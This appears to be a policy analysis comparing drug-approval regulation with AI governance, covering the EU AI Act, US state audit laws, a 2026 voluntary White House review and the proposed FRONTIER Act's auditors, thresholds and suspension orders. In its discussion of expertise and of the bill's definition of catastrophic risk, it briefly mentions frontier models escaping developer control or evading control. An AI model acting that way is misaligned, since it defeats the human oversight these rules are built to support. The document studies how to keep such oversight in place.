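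The sequel makes a better argument, that regulators have little reason to take risks because the public blames them for approving a harmful drug but seldom notices the people who die waiting for a good one. Emilia Javorsky agrees in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, although she supports approval for AI and works for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in frontier development. She also reports that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell roughly eightyfold between 1950 and 2010, and thinks regulators' declining tolerance for risk is an important reason.

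Deadlines can limit this caution. The 1938 law gave the FDA 60 days to reject a drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. But a short deadline can also be dangerous. The FDA held up thalidomide for about a year, and the reports of birth defects emerged during that time.

The harm from delay depends on the product. A city would lose little by waiting a year for a tool that ranks job applicants, since its recruiters can keep reading applications. A hospital that needed software to find security flaws before criminals did could lose a great deal. An approval law could allow early, limited use in such cases, as long as someone made sure the promised evidence eventually arrived.

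### Large companies and regulatory capture

Approval costs hurt small companies most. A large developer can pay for lawyers, trials and a long wait, but a start-up may run out of money. The R Street Institute article adds that established companies would help to write the rules and could use them to raise their rivals' costs. The head of one established company, OpenAI's Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023.

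Supporters largely concede that drug-style approval can favor large companies and leave the regulator dependent on industry money. Javorsky says that the cost of drug regulation effectively prices out many small and medium-sized companies, which then depend on large ones for investment. AI Now cites an estimate that fees from companies pay for 65% of the FDA's work. The agency negotiates the fees with the industry every five years and reports back on how it spent them. Public funding would remove this dependence on industry money, but it would be expensive. The FDA's budget was $7.2 billion in 2024. The Federal Trade Commission, which does much of the existing enforcement against AI companies, had $430 million in 2023.

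The usual proposal for protecting small companies is to regulate only the largest models, whose developers can afford it. This conflicts with AI Now's finding that approval works best for specific applications, because many small companies sell those. If applications needed approval, a start-up selling a hiring tool would have to pay for the whole trial, while the large company that supplied the underlying model might pay nothing. Cities that wanted to buy such tools could share the cost of a trial, or the government could pay for it and publish the results.

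Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work best in an industry with few companies, because a regulator can keep track of them. If so, a regulator might be tempted to tolerate market concentration that is bad for customers.

However, requiring approval can protect careful companies from careless competitors. Javorsky argues that before the FDA, drug companies that paid for thorough tests were at a disadvantage, which ended once every company had to run them. Without an approval requirement, a supplier that had paid for a trial would likewise be at a disadvantage when bidding for the city's contract against one that had not.

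### Who has the expertise

Thierer and Chilson doubt that a single agency could be expert in AI, because the technology has uses in every industry. They argue that an agency with authority over all of these uses would end up regulating the whole economy, and that existing agencies already understand fields such as transport and medicine better than it would. Tutt favors a single agency because one algorithm might both drive a car and fly a plane, and because ten agencies would compete for the same few specialists.

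Each argument applies to a different part of the problem. Officials judging whether a hiring tool works need to understand hiring and statistics far more than neural networks. But employment agencies lack the technical expertise to judge whether a frontier model could escape its developer's control.

Mangu-Ward (2024), in *We Absolutely Do Not Need an FDA for AI*, doubts more generally that politicians can predict where AI is going any better than the leading experts, who disagree about it. But a regulator that demands evidence doesn't have to make that prediction, just as FDA reviewers don't have to guess which drugs will work. It does have to know what good evidence looks like, and experts don't agree on that for frontier models either.

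### Political misuse and free speech

A government that can block a product can use that power against companies it dislikes. Castro (2026) warns in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that developers would compete on their relations with regulators instead of the quality of their models.

One reply is that governments can pressure companies without an approval law. Juan Londoño, who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed. Yet in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), he argues that the White House's informal vetting of models in 2026 may be worse, because companies had no public standard to meet and no clear way to appeal. Congress could pass a law that requires published criteria and written reasons, and gives companies a right to challenge a refusal. Political pressure would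 still be possible, but the law would leave evidence that a court could examine.

Courts could strike down an approval law on free speech grounds. American courts are very reluctant to allow prior restraint, which means requiring the government's permission before publishing something. Castro argues that AI models are information products, closer to publishing than to drugs, and that the law should punish misuse afterwards. AI Now also expects constitutional challenges, and suggests that a rule about selling a product may be less open to challenge than one about marketing it.

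The objection is strongest for a chatbot that writes essays and answers political questions. It is weaker for the ranking tool, which produces a score that an employer uses to make a decision about someone else. Courts already allow laws against discriminatory hiring, and a rule that requires evidence about a hiring method looks more like those laws than like censorship. Even so, a new agency would need precise powers from Congress, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of courts deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear laws.

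### Models from elsewhere

Finally, Castro objects that an American approval law would not stop other countries from building advanced models, and that anyone could download any that were published. In Castro's view, American companies would bear the law's costs, while criminals would use models it didn't cover.

This argument is largely right about deliberate misuse, because someone who wants to attack a hospital's computers will use software whether or not the regulator has approved it. It is much less persuasive about ordinary products. The FDA can refuse entry to foreign drugs that appear to break its rules, and a city or a hospital is unlikely to buy a tool that it can't legally use.

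Strict rules don't always drive business to countries with looser ones. European drug regulators used to ask for less evidence than the FDA. Over time they moved towards the American standard, and according to Carpenter and Ezell, many observers now consider them stricter than the FDA.

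## Recent laws and bills compared with drug approval

The EU requires much less of the company that makes the city's ranking tool than it does of a drug maker. Under the EU's AI Act, the company can check its own product, declare that it complies and start selling. American lawmakers have concentrated on frontier developers, but no American law makes these developers wait for a regulator's approval. Most of the duties described below have not taken effect yet, so the legal texts are evidence of what lawmakers chose but not of how well it works.

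### Self-certification in the EU

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a company sells a high-risk system. The idea comes from EU product safety law, which covers goods such as toys and machinery. Who carries out the assessment depends on the product:

- For hiring, education, credit scoring and most other sensitive uses, the company assesses itself.
- For biometric systems, such as facial recognition, the company can assess itself only if it has followed harmonised standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an organisation that a national government has approved to inspect products.
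- AI in products that already need outside inspection, including many medical devices, goes through that inspection.

The company behind the ranking tool would check that its quality management meets the act's requirements, examine its own technical documents, and confirm that it built the tool as they describe. It would then sign a declaration, add the CE mark and register the tool in an EU database. No outsider would have to review the tool beforehand, though a national regulator could later demand the documents or take the tool off the market.

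Parts of this resemble drug regulation. The company has to test the tool before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance, much as a drug trial has a fixed endpoint. It also has to repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, unless it planned and documented the change at the first assessment. But the company picks the measures and thresholds itself, and it doesn't have to show that the city hires better staff with the tool than without it.

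The European standard EN 18286, released as a draft for public comment in October 2025, covers quality management under the act. As with the data standards, companies that follow it are presumed to comply only once the EU has cited it, and following it doesn't show that a particular tool ranks people fairly.

The high-risk rules were due to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026. Because the standards were late, the EU postponed that date to 2 December 2027 and moved the date for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The delay is understandable, since companies would otherwise have had to comply without agreed methods. But it also exempts more tools, because a tool that a private employer buys before the rules apply is exempt until its design changes significantly.

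There is a practical case for self-certification. The EU tightened its rules for medical devices in 2017 and later had to extend the deadlines, partly because there were too few notified bodies to do the inspections. Having them inspect every hiring tool as well could have made the delays longer. The EU also closed the gap that New York left open, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, however much weight recruiters give its scores. But a company that misjudges its own tool can still sell it, and the regulator may find out only after people complain.

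General-purpose models have separate rules. The act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations (additions, multiplications and similar steps) to train it. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but doesn't need permission to release it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers and make them restrict or withdraw a model.

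### Audit laws in Illinois and California

In the United States, the states acted first. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank report that follows state bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest bills failed, while more modest ones, which matched what companies already did, became law. In California, for example, the governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required yearly outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents but does not require an audit.

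Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires yearly outside audits from 2028. This is still much weaker than drug approval, because a developer may release several models between audits.

California followed in September 2026 with two laws on AI assessors. SB 813 provides for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers or systems. AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors. A registry can make it easier to find an auditor and to complain about a bad one, but registration is evidence of an auditor's skill only if someone tests for it.

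### From a comparison with drugs to a voluntary review

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser in the White House, compared a possible process for AI models with the FDA's approval of drugs. But the executive order that followed in June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary review of frontier models and ruled out mandatory licensing.

By September outsiders still didn't know how the White House's review worked. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, reports that the White House had given a handful of technology companies a high-level description in August. Campaign groups wrote to ask for the details, and one, Protect Democracy, sued to get them. Drug companies don't have to follow the FDA's guidance documents, but they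 can read them before they design a trial. A developer that wasn't among the companies briefed in August could not have prepared for the review, and outsiders could not judge whether it was demanding.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a firmer measure, the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws, according to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to act. The draft also covered topics such as workforce development and AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

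On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The official announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), presents the bill as part of the same project. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI audits, welcomed the bill's narrower limits on state law and its "strong auditing provisions".

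*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Semafor thought the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027 was one that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still drafting. Neither that bill nor the FRONTIER Act had become law by early December, and any bill Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

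### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. The money is counted over the previous three years, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of release; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
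| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

The bill deals only with catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Discrimination in hiring is outside this definition, so the bill would not address the ranking tool. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan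 notes the same focus on catastrophe in the June draft and in state bills.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the IVOs. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. Once hired, an IVO would have access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and its assessment would also cover models the developer used only internally. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not edit the report before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether the fixes were adequate. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy.

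The bill comes closest to drug law in its standard for these assessments. The IVO has to judge whether the developer reduces risk enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. FDA reviewers also weigh benefits against harms, but they have trial results for both, while the bill doesn't require anyone to measure a model's benefits.

If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the decision if that is sooner. To keep the restrictions in place for longer, the Secretary must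 issue a final order, with written reasons, before the provisional order lapses. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time.

Anyone who broke an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to prison. The developer could challenge a final order in court, but could challenge a provisional one only on constitutional grounds.

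This would reverse the burden of proof in drug law, since a model could go on sale unless the government found an imminent catastrophic risk. A serious risk that was not imminent would not justify an order. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out the kind of informal pressure on developers that Londoño criticises, at least when such a risk is the reason for it.

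In exchange for federal rules, states would lose the power to impose new obligations on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws this is aimed at. New York City's audit law would survive because it regulates employers that use AI. The timing looks flawed, because the limit on state laws has no delayed start, but developers would have a year to publish a framework and arrange an audit. Unless courts decided that "new" obligations did not include existing ones, states could not enforce their own rules on frameworks during that year, even though the federal ones would not yet apply.

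### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, calls for published safety frameworks, regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator for each frontier developer. The full version, Anthropic (2026), adds that compliance with federal rules should not in itself protect a company from liability under state law, and that any override of state law should be narrow. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that the company was then preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon in court, so it had reasons to care about its reputation.

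### The main rules side by side

| | Who is covered | Who checks | When | Against what | What the public can read | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | Makers of new medicines | FDA staff, using the company's trials | Before sale | Evidence of safety and benefit for a stated use | The label and part of the FDA's analysis | The FDA, by not approving |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Developers of systems for listed uses, such as hiring | Usually the developer | Before sale, once the rules apply | The act's requirements, with test thresholds set by the developer | An entry in an EU database | A national regulator, usually after sale |
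| EU rules for the largest general-purpose models | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | The developer; the Commission can also evaluate a model | Before and after release | A general duty to assess and reduce systemic risk | A summary of the training data | The Commission |
| June 2026 executive order | Frontier developers that volunteer | The federal government | Before wider release | Criteria that were still secret in September | The order, but not the details of the review | Nobody, under the order itself |
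| FRONTIER Act, large developers | See the tiers above | An auditor hired by the developer | Every year | The developer's own safety framework | A summary and a redacted report | The Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | See the tiers above | Also a licensed IVO hired by the developer | At least every six months | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | A summary and a redacted report | The Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent |

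Only the rules in the first row require a company to prove a benefit, and only those rules keep a product off the market if the regulator does nothing.

### Judging a company by its own promises

The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework. One developer might promise to test every model for help with biological weapons before any employee uses it, then miss one test. Another might promise to test "where appropriate" and never do so. The first would have broken its promise, but the second arguably wouldn't have, even though it tested less. Because a broken promise could cost up to $1 million a day, lawyers would have good reason to keep the promises vague. Europe's platform audits ran into a similar problem when platforms set their own benchmarks.

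The bill addresses this in several ways. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. A developer that made a significant change to its framework would have to publish its reasons within 30 days, so critics could see when it had weakened a promise. There is also a practical argument for starting with companies' own rules, because developers currently know more than officials about how to test their models, and detailed official rules could soon be out of date.

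The IVO is the best answer, since it would judge both whether the framework was good enough and whether the developer had followed it. But only very large developers would need one. A company that had spent $9 billion on AI in three years would face only the yearly audit, though its models could be just as dangerous.

The IVO would also have to apply a standard that nobody knows how to measure. Suppose a model's benefits are worth $20 billion a year, and the worst accident it might cause would do $1 trillion of damage. If the accident has a 1% chance of happening in a year, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 3% the expected loss is $30 billion and it fails. No existing test could tell those probabilities apart. The people who gain from the model may also not be the ones it endangers, and the bill doesn't specify how to weigh one group against the other.

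### Finding enough auditors

If eight developers each needed a standing team of 25, they would need 200 of the few hundred specialists that Brundage and colleagues think exist. Requiring IVOs to be independent of the AI industry would shrink the supply further, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them.

More staff would not fix the lack of reliable evaluation methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a federal blueprint from OpenAI, arguing that its most important requirements, including outside audits and severe-risk evaluations, depend on methods that don't exist yet. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) likewise says that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are very hard to build,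 although it says outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest.

Supporters can reply that demand has to come first, because few people will train as auditors if nobody has to hire them. The FRONTIER Act makes some allowance for a slow start. IVOs could subcontract specialised work, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether there were enough IVOs. Very large developers would not need an IVO until a year after the government had licensed one that could take on a client. This delay is sensible, but if no suitable organisation applied, the most demanding part of the law would never take effect. New York's experience suggests that a market for audits can also grow quickly even when the audits are not very good.

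The bill would make the work more attractive by protecting licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct. Lam and colleagues instead suggest making auditors legally liable for false assurance, to keep them honest. But few organisations could insure themselves against a billion-dollar disaster, so full liability might leave nobody willing to do the job.

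A careless IVO would therefore mainly risk losing its licence. The government would have to revoke it if models the IVO had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. This gives IVOs a real incentive to look hard for problems, but it might also lead them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves, and a report with so many warnings can be hard to act on.

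### Thresholds based on computing power

All three tiers depend on 10²⁶ operations. For a typical language model, a common estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens would take about 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations. This is well above the EU's threshold but less than half of the American one. The FRONTIER Act also counts later training, such as fine-tuning, which would push some models over the threshold.

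A company counts as a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but the bill's duties mostly concern "frontier models", meaning those above it. The company's framework would have to cover those models, but the company would not have to publish a report when it released a model below the threshold. The Secretary of Commerce normally couldn't stop such a model unless it was derived from one already under an order. An IVO could find the company's treatment of its largest model excellent while a smaller, more capable model went unexamined.

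The problem is likely to grow. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider such efficiency gains when reviewing the threshold, but allows only increases. The EU's law is more flexible, since the Commission can change its threshold and designate models below it.

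Computing power still has advantages as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training starts, it doesn't depend on disputed tests, and it spares universities and small companies. If officials can only relax the rule, those companies also know that the law won't gradually expand to include them.

Congress could keep the filter and fix its worst fault by applying the duties to every large developer's most capable models, regardless of how much computing power was used to train them. This would need only a modest change because the bill already includes measures of revenue and spending. It would not cover a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply. To cover such a company, a law would have to define its scope by what models can do, and officials would need reliable tests of dangerous abilities before they could determine who was covered.
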